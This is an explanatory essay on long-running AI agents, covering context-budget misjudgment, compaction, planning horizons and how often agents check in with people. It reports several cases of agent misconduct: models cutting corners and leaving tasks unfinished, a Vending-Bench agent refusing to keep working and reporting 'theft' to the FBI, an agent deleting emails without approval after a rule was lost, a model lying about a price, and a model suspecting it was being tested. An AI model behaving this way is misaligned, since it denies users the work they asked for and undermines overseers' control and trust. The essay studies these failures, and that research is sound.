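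Sonnet 4.5 paid attention to its context window but misjudged how much space it had left. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, quotes a blog post by Cognition's researchers describing the problem. As the model approached what it took to be its limit, it summarized its work and made quicker decisions so that it could finish. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. The researchers wrote that it "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition called the behavior "context anxiety".

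Cognition then switched on a trial mode with a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model went back to working normally. Anthropic gives Sonnet 4.5's ordinary window as 200,000 tokens, so the usable space was about the same as before, and the main change was in the model's estimate of how much space it had. This is good evidence that a wrong estimate, rather than a real shortage, caused the shortcuts.

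A case report like this can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is, because engineers write up the runs that go wrong in interesting ways and don't count the uneventful ones.

### How the forecast comes true

Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window has used 120,000 tokens and needs 50,000 more to finish and test its work. The remaining 80,000 are enough, but the agent believes it has only 30,000, so it skips the tests, writes a summary and stops. The outcome matches its prediction that it wouldn't finish, and doesn't reveal the mistake because the agent never reached the real limit.

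Overestimates of remaining context are much easier to notice than underestimates, because an agent that wrongly believes it has 130,000 tokens left will run into the limit. A developer who looks only at how runs end will therefore tend to correct overestimates and miss underestimates. To catch an underestimate, someone has to compare the agent's figure with the harness's count, or repeat the job after changing what the agent believes, which is roughly what Cognition did.

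An agent's decision to stop also depends on how much work it thinks is left. Lin and colleagues found that agents usually underestimate the tokens a job still needs, which by itself would make them carry on too long. Underestimating the space left in the context window makes them more likely to stop too soon. An agent with both biases might stop at about the right time, and correcting only one could make its decisions worse.

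Cognition's cap replaced one false belief with another. The model now had reason to think it could use a million tokens when the harness allowed only 200,000, so it had less reason to save notes near the real limit. The researchers wrote that they now had to plan for when the model would summarize by itself and when they would need to intervene.

### Telling the agent how much room it has

Anthropic's servers report each request's token usage with the response, so the harness can track how full the context is, but it may not pass this figure on to the model. The pseudonymous developer hesreallyhim points out in *context-awareness* that Claude Code shows the figure to the user in a status line, while the model has to estimate it, mostly from the length of the conversation. The developer's plugin gives the model the percentage used, the rate of use and a rough number of tool calls left. If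 60,000 tokens remain and recent calls have added 4,000 each, that number is 15. A single 30,000-token test log would cut it to seven, so even an exact count of the space left gives only a rough forecast of how much more the agent can do.

A count does not guarantee good decisions either. Sonnet 4.5 is designed to receive one automatically, yet it still rushed its work in Devin. It is unclear whether the model misused the count or never received it there. Liu and colleagues tested a running count of tool calls, which did help agents finish within a tight limit.

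Anthropic also saw agents hurry in its own tests. It reports that compaction alone didn't stop this, because the same agent continues with a shortened history and may still act as if it is running out of context. Its engineers instead cleared the context completely and started a new agent with a written handoff describing the current state and the next steps. The new agent can only work from what the handoff contains.

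Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later used these resets as an example of how a harness's assumptions become outdated as models improve, in this case with Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's Silas Alberti says that earlier models could stay on task for an hour at most, while Claude Fable 5 once worked for eight hours overnight and made real progress. Both are vendors' accounts, and the second is a customer story based on one engineer's impressions.

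These reports also don't show that newer models estimate their remaining context more accurately. Fable 5 has a million-token window by default, so it may seldom get close enough to its limit to rush, like Sonnet 4.5 under Cognition's cap. A fair test would use tasks that barely fit in the window.

### What summaries and notes lose

*Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs rather than a last resort. Compaction also depends on a forecast, because whatever writes the summary has to predict what the agent will need later. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

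*KVMem* (2026) argues that better reasoning can't repair this loss. Two histories might differ in one detail, such as whether the user allowed the agent to delete files. If the summary omits that detail, both histories can produce the same summary, and the model can't work out from it which one is true. The model may also have no sign that anything is missing, because such errors can't be detected from the compacted context alone (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026).

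Agents seem to keep track of the task much better than of the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, for models with million-token windows, forcing compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed task scores. But on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. An agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but it can't recover the rules this way because they exist only in the context. In real users' coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone far more often than descriptions of what to build.

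The first compaction appears to be the riskiest. About one in three rules survived ten compactions, which implies that each compaction after the first dropped only about 7% of the remaining rules on average. If each had dropped about one in three, as the first did, almost none would have survived.

A missing rule can change what the agent thinks it may do. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user tells an agent to continue after a compaction, and the agent deletes ten emails without approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints on the first paper's test set. This is far worse than the loss of one rule in three on ProgramBench, but the tasks and constraints were different, so neither figure is a general rate. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the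 summary preserved most of them.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss. It cites a result in which agents solved as many SWE-bench Verified tasks, at lower cost, when old tool results were replaced with placeholders as when summarizing was used. This is weak support, because task scores barely change when rules are lost, but placeholders do leave the user's own words intact. Since September 2025, Anthropic has offered a similar feature that clears old tool results, along with a tool for keeping notes outside the context.

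Sonnet 4.5 readily wrote notes to files, which survive compaction. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, lists this habit among the reasons Cognition had to rewrite Devin. But notes can become outdated. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

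An agent's notes about its permissions can become wrong even if the facts stay the same. Suppose an agent notes that it may wipe the test database if the database manager agrees. When the memory system later merges the agent's notes, it might keep "may wipe the test database" and drop the condition. Researchers found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

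### The vending machine

An agent can also misjudge its surroundings when it has all the information it needs in view. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes several such runs in a simulation where an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. The agent emails suppliers, waits a few days for deliveries and tells a sub-agent that does the physical work to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages and could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history.

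The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days, and the agent sold nothing. It wrongly believed that its orders had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The sub-agent reported errors because the goods weren't there. Backlund and Petersson found that runs usually failed in this way. The agent gets an expected arrival date from a confirmation email and assumes on the morning of that date that the goods have come, but they arrive later in the day. Checking the storage again would have solved the problem.

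Instead, the agent decided that it had a system failure. It also believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, although the real condition was ten consecutive days without paying the daily fee. Because of these two beliefs, it expected a deadline that didn't exist. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it announced that it was closing the business. When the fee continued, it took this for theft and tried to report it to the FBI. By its own count it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days, but it refused to do any more work.

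The agent correctly saw real errors and real fees, but misread them because it explained each one using an earlier mistake. It believed the goods had arrived, so it took the errors as signs of a broken system, and it believed the business had closed, so it took the fees for theft. Observing its surroundings more often would not have helped unless it had also questioned those beliefs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a simpler mistake. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for a refund from thirty days to one second, although the goods had been delivered. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an email it had already read, realized that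 the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, and began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the 30,000-token context filled up was only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after that point, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before it. GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history. The researchers concluded that the breakdowns don't seem to come from memory limits.

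That conclusion is a little too strong. With only nine averages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the context had filled and the oldest messages had begun to drop out of it, so forgetting may have contributed to some failures. The results are better evidence against the idea that agents fail simply because their input is too long.

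### Current models on the successor

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can cheat or go out of business, and the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. In the original test, every model, on average, eventually stopped selling. The best current models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The new tools may explain some of this improvement, but these agents evidently cope with late deliveries well enough to stay in business.

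In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average final balance of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the leader's balance.

Agents on the new test still act on wrong beliefs about prices, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that models misremember prices "all the time". The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, thirteen steps later, told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00. Opus had asked for a $1.00 price and been refused, and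 Andon Labs classed the claim as deception, though it resembles a memory error. Anyone collecting cases of outdated beliefs has to rule out deception, which usually requires the agent's full log.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628, after spending much of the year suspecting that it was being tested. 新智元, citing a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says that caution was only part of the reason for the low score, and that the model's memory was also poor. Its suspicion was largely correct, since the benchmark does include failing suppliers and customers who demand refunds, but it still needed another supplier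 whether or not the closure was part of a test.

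## Planning experiments: how far ahead to plan before revising

The vending agents that broke down had based dozens of later decisions on one wrong belief about a delivery. An obvious remedy is to have agents "plan shorter", which could mean reducing any of three quantities. Lookahead is how many steps the plan covers. Commitment is how many of those steps the agent carries out before replanning (revising the plan in light of new observations). Detail is how precisely the plan describes its later steps.

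How far ahead the agent plans, how many steps it takes before replanning, and how much detail it gives each step can vary separately. In the library job, the agent might plan all sixty steps, carry out three and plan again. It might write the next three steps as exact commands and the last forty as "convert the report module, then run all the tests".

### Looking far ahead and committing to one step

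In receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model-predictive control, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. The end of the plan therefore moves forward with every step.

Suppose the owner of a full battery can sell its charge once. The price at noon is $50, and the forecasts are $40 for one o'clock and $90 for two o'clock. A controller that looks one hour ahead sells at noon, while one that looks two hours ahead waits. At one o'clock the forecast for two o'clock drops to $30. Because the second controller had committed only to the first hour of its plan, it can now sell for $40 instead of waiting as planned and getting $30.

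*How long is long enough?* (2024), a study of energy storage, gives an exact test of whether a plan looks far enough ahead. In its example, the operator plans 36 periods to decide what to do in the first 24. The plan is long enough if no prices after the 36th period could change the best decisions for those 24. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines the "effective planning horizon" as the length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit. With perfect forecasts, planning further ahead than this wastes computation but does no other harm.

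### Why a shorter view can be better

Planning further ahead can make decisions worse when forecasts are imperfect. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a bound that explains why. The paper expresses lookahead as a discount factor γ, so that a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. This corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. The true objective has discount factor γ₀, and the planner may use a smaller γ.

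The planner in their analysis estimates its model of the environment from *n* observations of each action in each state. With high probability, the reward it loses compared with the best possible strategy is at most

*R*(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + *RC*/((1 − γ)²√*n*),

where *R* is the largest reward per step and *C* grows slowly with the number of strategies the planner might choose.

The first term is the loss from planning too few steps ahead, and it disappears when γ = γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It is at least a hundred times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9, and four times as much data roughly halves it. The best lookahead is therefore usually between the shortest and the longest, and it gets longer as the model improves.

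Jiang and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting. A planner that counts only the next reward has one possible strategy, which is to take the largest reward available. Planning further ahead adds more possible strategies, including some that look best only because of chance patterns in the data.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. In problems as small as the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, it can exceed the largest possible loss, so their experiments are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ₀ to 0.99. With 5 to 50 short runs as data, the best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65. This means the planner did best looking about two or three steps ahead, although the objective extended about a hundred steps.

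They found the same pattern when the simulator was accurate but the planner had time for only a limited number of simulated runs. An intermediate depth worked best, and that depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Even an agent with a perfect model may therefore do better by planning less far ahead if it can't search the longer horizon properly.

In *HaM-World* (2026), the controller replans from a real observation at every step, which isolates the effect of lookahead. The best lookahead on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Increasing it from the usual 6 steps to 20 lowered the score on three of the tasks, by 9% to 86%, and took three to five times as much computation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varied lookahead from state to state, shortening it where the model's accumulated error was larger, and this made learning more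 efficient.

Jiang and colleagues' formula doesn't apply directly to a language model, which doesn't estimate its picture of the environment from a known number of observations. The tradeoff probably still applies, since agents in the computer-use tests described earlier stopped benefiting from simulation after two or three steps.

### Short simulated runs from real states

Roboticists also found a way to use an inaccurate model for long tasks during training. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started many short simulated runs from states the robot had actually visited, rather than simulating whole tasks from the beginning. The simulated experience could then cover late parts of a 1,000-step task without a 1,000-step simulation. The idea goes back to Dyna, a 1990 method that simulated one step at a time.

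Their first theoretical bound allowed for so much model error that the best choice under it was not to use the model at all. They then measured how accurate the model remained when behavior changed, and included that measurement in the bound. Under the revised bound, short runs of the model were worthwhile if it was accurate enough.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a leading method without a model reached after 3 million. On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the simulated runs from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps did worse, and runs of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. These are old results about training small controllers, and they don't show how many steps ahead a language-model agent should plan.

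### Never, sometimes or always

Experiments on language-model agents have mostly varied how often the agent revises its plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B write a plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. They worked mainly in Crafter, a survival game where the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan.

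| Agent | When it plans | Reward in Crafter | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning every four steps beat both extremes, though by only about a tenth, and it used 20 times as many tokens as never planning. The large model also did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency in a second environment, where it had to find its way through a network while seeing only nearby connections. There, the agent that planned at every step turned back most often, apparently because it kept changing its plan.

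The best planning interval depended on the model and the task. On the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with a single plan near the start, than with frequent planning. In TextWorld, a set of text games, planning helped only moderately and the results were noisy. Part of Gemini's decline in Crafter was an artifact of the model sometimes confusing the plan marker with other markers it had learned in training.

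Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work, because they tended to plan either always or never. Training worked, but only after the small model had learned from 1,024 example runs that mixed planned and unplanned steps. Without those examples, reinforcement learning with planning produced a worse agent (0.210) than reinforcement learning without it (0.274).

Even when these agents kept an old plan, they read each new observation and chose each action separately. The experiment therefore tests how often to rewrite a plan, but provides little evidence about carrying out several actions without reading the observations in between.

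Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, tested that kind of commitment with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Every plan covered the same number of steps. The robot completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 29.4 at every two steps, 16.8 at every four and 12.9 at every six.

Two further results suggest that frequent replanning helped by letting the robot search again and see further past the end of its old plan, rather than by correcting the model's errors. When the robot replanned every four steps but searched four times as long each time, it completed 34.2 tasks. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the exact simulator, the robot completed 60 tasks by replanning every step, compared with 42 by replanning every four. There were almost no prediction errors in that test,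 so correcting them can't explain the difference. The researchers didn't test the longer search at every step, so frequent replanning may still improve on longer search alone.

### Planning everything and revising on failure

A more extreme policy is to write the whole plan at the start and revise it only when something fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with planning one tool call at a time. Four models answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia, with up to 30 tool calls each.

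Planning everything first and planning step by step differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Planning everything first was 15 and 17 points more accurate for Gemini 3 Flash on two database sets, while step-by-step planning was 10 points more accurate for Qwen3-235B on the Wikipedia questions. Step-by-step agents typically processed two to three times as many input tokens, or more. Some of the extra tokens were tool descriptions, which the model processes again at every call, so caching would narrow the price gap.

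These results apply to well-defined lookups in data that do not change while the agent works. Otani and colleagues say step-by-step planning may remain better for exploratory tasks. Their agents replanned only when a tool call failed, so a call that returned a plausible but wrong answer would not trigger a new plan.

Full plans become riskier when the agent can't see everything it needs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared agents that guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal with cautious agents that relied only on what they had seen. The tasks were finding a coin among nine rooms and moving household objects. The two kinds of agent solved about the same number of tasks, but the cautious ones attempted far fewer impossible actions in the coin task.

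In the coin task, guessing reduced model calls by about 40% when the agents received accurate statistics, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time. Without those statistics, guessing saved few calls. The agents treated the probabilities almost as facts, which would be dangerous if the figures were wrong. Huang and colleagues tested only accurate figures. The cautious agents never received the statistics, so some of the 40% reduction may come from better information rather than longer plans.

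### Replanning when a prediction fails

Replanning at fixed intervals wastes effort when everything goes as expected and can be too slow when it doesn't. Several systems instead have the agent write down the expected result of each step and replan if the actual result differs. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot agent might predict that two glued blocks will rise together. If the blocks separate, the agent stops and can then revise the plan, run another test or correct its simulator. *PreAct* (2026) applies the idea to repeated computer tasks. A stored program runs without calling the language model as long as each screen matches the prediction, and the model takes over when one doesn't.

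Replanning in response to specific signals, rather than on a fixed schedule, can greatly reduce the number of replans or model calls. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned only when its partner's behavior contradicted its beliefs about that partner. In one setting, it replanned twice per run and earned a reward of 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490. Robot agents in *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replanned when there were signs of poor progress. They used at most two model calls per run on average, compared with 57 to 110 for a check every five steps. Of the runs in which they replanned, 34% to 61% succeeded.

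But a trigger can save calls without picking good moments. Two replans at random times might have worked as well for the agent with a partner, and the comparison included no other agent that replanned so rarely. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their pushing task. At the settings they had chosen in advance, none of their four triggers clearly beat replanning at random moments at the same average rate. More sensitive settings sometimes did, but they never clearly beat a schedule copied from the same trigger's run on a different task. Most of the advantage seems to have come from replanning early in the run, which a fixed schedule could also do. These results come from one short task, and triggers may be more useful where surprises are rare and serious.

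Replanning triggers also depend on reliable observation. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) points out that models that interpret images can change their answers drastically between views, so simply comparing expected and observed states can cause constant replanning. Its robots replan when the plan's estimated chance of success may have fallen below a threshold, when the next action looks unsafe, or when the plan runs out before reaching the goal.

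### Coarse plans with detail added later

An agent can plan far ahead without predicting every command. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) traces this approach to older reinforcement-learning systems in which a manager set subgoals and workers carried them out. Paglieri and colleagues note that high-level plans stay useful longer because small changes don't invalidate them, though they give less guidance about what to do next.

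Some evidence from web agents supports adding detail to plans late. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents revised their plans after exploring the site. Perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. The revised plans probably fitted the site better.

Dividing the work between a planner and an actor adds a source of error, because the two can disagree about the current situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found such disagreements in 26.5% of cases when both roles used Claude Opus 5 and 41.6% when both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Replacing screenshots with text descriptions reduced these figures to 9.6% and 2.5%. An actor can also follow every subgoal while the planner misunderstands the situation, so following the plan is weak evidence that the plan is still right.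 None of these studies varied the level of detail alone, so the best level is unknown.

### The case against short plans

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can miss a dependency between distant steps. Suppose the company in the library job wants the old program's output compared with the new one's at the end. The agent has to save the old output before changing anything, but if it looks only five steps ahead, it has no reason to. Jiang, Singh and Tewari show in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, even with an accurate model, the loss from shallow planning depends on how a problem's rewards and transitions are arranged.

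An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can also use up scarce resources early. If the test server allows three full runs a day, the agent may use all three because each seems worthwhile at the time, and have none left for the finished program. To avoid both problems, the agent has to look far ahead, but not in much detail. Two lines in a coarse plan, "save the old output first" and "keep one test run for the end", would be enough.

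Frequent replanning can make an agent switch back and forth between plans, like the agents that kept turning back in Paglieri and colleagues' network. The agent can also get stuck repeating the same action. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same tool call in 45.5% of tasks when it planned step by step and in 5.9% when it planned everything first. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan encourages the model to change its strategy instead of retrying the same call.

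Finally, planning uses the resources that the agent is trying to conserve. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that as the context grows, revisions become slower and their duration harder to predict. Suppose the agent in the library job writes a 500-token plan at each of its sixty steps and keeps the old plans in its context. Re-reading them adds 885,000 tokens to the original 4.14 million, which pushes the job over its five-million-token limit. Planning every ten steps would add only 102,000.

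## Checking in with people: how often, and on what signal

When an agent replans, it can use only what it already knows and what its tools can find out. A check-in, in which the agent reports to a person or asks for a decision, can also give it the person's intent, permission, a larger budget, or outside facts. In the library job, the person might explain that customers rely on the old date format in exported reports, allow a restart of a shared test server, raise the five-million-token limit, or mention that a colleague is about to delete the module the agent is converting.

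About half of Claude's pauses in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were to settle what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 35% of pauses were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Another 23% were to get access or approval, and 21% were to gather test results or other diagnostic information. Requests for more budget are not among the five most common reasons, perhaps because most stretches of work were too short to run into a limit.

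### How long to work between checks

Suppose a check-in takes *C* minutes, and errors that the agent doesn't notice come at random, once every *M* minutes on average. If the agent works for *T* minutes between checks, checking costs *C*/*T* minutes per minute of work. The chance of an error in any one interval is roughly *T*/*M*. On average the error comes halfway through, so the agent builds on it for *T*/2 minutes before the person catches it. That work has to be redone, which costs *T*/(2*M*) per minute of work. The total cost is

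*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

and it is lowest when the two parts are equal, at *T* = √(2*CM*).

Computer operators have used the same formula for half a century to decide how often to save a running program. Young derived it in 1974, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, to replace rules of thumb that had little justification. He applied it to an IBM machine that failed about every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save its work, and got an interval of 21 minutes. A crash is obvious at once and destroys the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's unnoticed error spoils the work done from then until the next check. The formula applies to both because each loses half an interval of work on average.

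For a two-minute check, the best interval is 31 minutes if errors come every four hours (*M* = 240) and 76 minutes if they come once every 24 hours of work (*M* = 1,440). The table shows the share of working time spent checking and redoing work.

| Time between checks | Cost with an error every 240 minutes | Cost with an error every 1,440 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 41% | 40% |
| 15 minutes | 16% | 14% |
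| 31 minutes | 13% | 8% |
| 76 minutes | 18% | 5% |
| 120 minutes | 27% | 6% |

However reliable the agent is, checking every five minutes in a four-hour run means nearly 50 check-ins and more than an hour and a half of a person's time, which may be most of what she hoped to save by delegating the job. With checks every two hours, a reliable agent loses almost no extra time, but an unreliable one would waste about a quarter of its time.

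A check-in interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only a quarter. This helps because nobody knows *M* precisely. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned a factor of twelve. If *M* is equally uncertain, a check-in interval chosen for the middle of that range would raise the total by only about a fifth, even if the true value were at either end.

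A time horizon can supply a rough value of *M* once it is converted from human time to agent time. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon, so it fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it works four times as fast as a person. Each of those tasks takes the agent thirty minutes. Under constant risk, this corresponds to a fatal error every 43 minutes of the agent's own time on average, and a two-minute check every 13 minutes. Skipping the conversion would double the interval between checks.

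### What goes into the cost of a check

The two minutes in these examples cover only reading a report and replying. If the person takes twenty minutes to see the message and the agent waits, *C* is 22 minutes. With errors every four hours, it is then best to check in less often, about every 103 minutes, and the total share of time lost rises from 13% to 43%.

The agent can avoid most of this loss if it works on something else while it waits. Large computers already do this when they save their work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that a full save may take several minutes in the background but hold up the main job for only a few seconds, and that only those seconds count in the formula. While an agent waits to hear which date format to use, it could convert the modules that don't export dates. If all the remaining work depends on the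 answer, it has to wait or guess.

Interruptions also take more of the person's time than the reply itself. If she needs five minutes to get back into her own work after each two-minute check, *C* is seven and the best interval is 58 minutes. If she supervises five agents that each check in every 31 minutes, the replies alone take up a third of her time. If the agents also ask at different moments, she gets a request about every six minutes and never has time to get back into her own work. She would do better to have the agents save up routine questions for her to answer together.

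### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that risk stays constant, that every check catches every error, and that the person and the agent can undo bad work.

Young knew the first assumption was doubtful even for computers. He observed that failures tend to come in groups, because people often wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. Agents may have the same problem, since models make more mistakes when their context already contains some. If errors come five times as often after one is found, *M* falls from 240 minutes to 48, and the next check should come after 14 minutes instead of 31. A person who has just corrected an agent should therefore check again sooner than usual. The intervals can get longer if the risk falls during a run, but there is only weak evidence that it falls within a single task.

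Checks that miss errors have a larger effect. If each quick check has an independent 50% chance of catching an existing error, the error survives for one and a half intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval shortens to 18 minutes, and the total time lost rises from 13% to 22%. A more careful check that catches everything would lose less time overall if it took less than six minutes, which is three times the length of the quick check.

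Checking more often doesn't help if the person misses the same error every time. This can happen when every report repeats the agent's misreading of the instructions and shows that the agent's own tests passed. A more useful report would list the agent's assumptions and the tests that failed, so that the person can question them.

The third assumption can be wrong to varying degrees. If each minute of work on a wrong assumption takes two minutes to undo and redo, the best interval between check-ins falls from 31 minutes to 22. Saved versions of the files help because the agent can restore the last good one instead of undoing its changes one by one. But they can't reverse some actions, such as emailing a customer or deleting the only copy of a file.

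Some mistakes have to be caught before the agent acts, however recently a person last checked its work. Whether a check is worthwhile then depends on the chance that the action is wrong and the damage it would do. Suppose an agent is about to delete a configuration file that would take ten hours to rebuild. If there is a 1% chance that the deletion is a mistake, the expected loss is six minutes, so a two-minute check that would catch the mistake is worth making. The agent should skip the check only if it is more than 99.7% sure that the deletion is right. If an edit has a 10% chance of being wrong but takes five minutes to reverse, the expected loss is thirty seconds, which is less than the check would take, so the agent should go ahead.

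These checks don't need to be frequent. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would need approval about eight times, which would take a person sixteen minutes at two minutes each. But the rate varies widely between tasks. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most actions are easy to reverse, while an agent that answers customers' emails might take an irreversible action every few steps. The estimate also relies on Claude's classifications, which don't separate real actions from ones taken in tests.

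### Four possible triggers

Checking in at a fixed interval doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, so it limits how long an error can go unnoticed even if the agent is confident and wrong. The harness should run the timer, since some agents are poor at keeping to a requested time. But the timer may go off in the middle of an edit, when half the files follow the old rules and half the new ones, and the person can't easily tell whether anything is wrong.

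Milestones avoid that problem. When the agent has converted one module and run its tests, a person has finished work to review, so the check is quicker and more likely to catch an error. But an agent that is stuck never reaches the next milestone, which is when a person is most needed. Young faced a mild version of this problem. His operators could save only at the end of a step, and steps differed in length, so he treated his interval as a target they would not always hit exactly. For an agent, it is sensible to check at milestones but set a maximum time between checks.

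The weak mid-task confidence reports described earlier make it doubtful that stated uncertainty is the most efficient trigger, even though it would ideally limit requests to times when the agent needed help. A rule that interrupted web research runs if confidence was low at the halfway point would have stopped nearly all of them. A person who answered all those requests would do nearly as much work as if the agent had asked every time.

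An agent that can't tell whether a whole run will succeed may still be able to tell when an instruction is ambiguous, for example that "convert the dates" has two possible meanings. If both are equally likely and a wrong guess would take *R* minutes to fix, asking is worthwhile when half of *R* exceeds *C*, the minutes a check takes. A two-minute check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong guess would take more than four minutes to fix. The best time to ask is at the start, when the agent has built nothing on the answer and the person is probably still at her desk. Asking five questions in one message also disrupts her much less than sending five messages an hour apart.

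So it makes sense to add a check when an agent is doubtful, but not to skip one just because it is confident. Doubts about budget are also a good reason to check. Stopping at the first answer of "impossible" sometimes ended runs that would have succeeded. If the harness sent that answer to a person instead, a false alarm would take a few minutes of her time rather than end the run, and she could raise the limit if the job was worth it.

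The stakes of the next action are often easier to judge than the agent's chance of success. A harness can recognize many risky commands by their form, without a forecast from the agent, and hold them until a person approves. These include commands that delete files, send messages, make payments or change a live website. A simple list of commands will hold some harmless actions, such as deleting a file that has a backup, and miss some harmful ones, such as a harmless-looking settings change that might expose private data. This trigger also misses a long series of small, reversible mistakes, so it needs to be combined with a time limit.

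### What people do with deployed agents

Anthropic's usage study measured the length of Claude's turns in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Almost every turn therefore ended before the first check on a two-hour schedule, and the great majority before the first check on a 31-minute one.

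Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits were part of the limit. Anthropic also cites Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but cautions that time horizon and turn length aren't directly comparable. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, and few people would leave an agent alone with a task it fails half the time.

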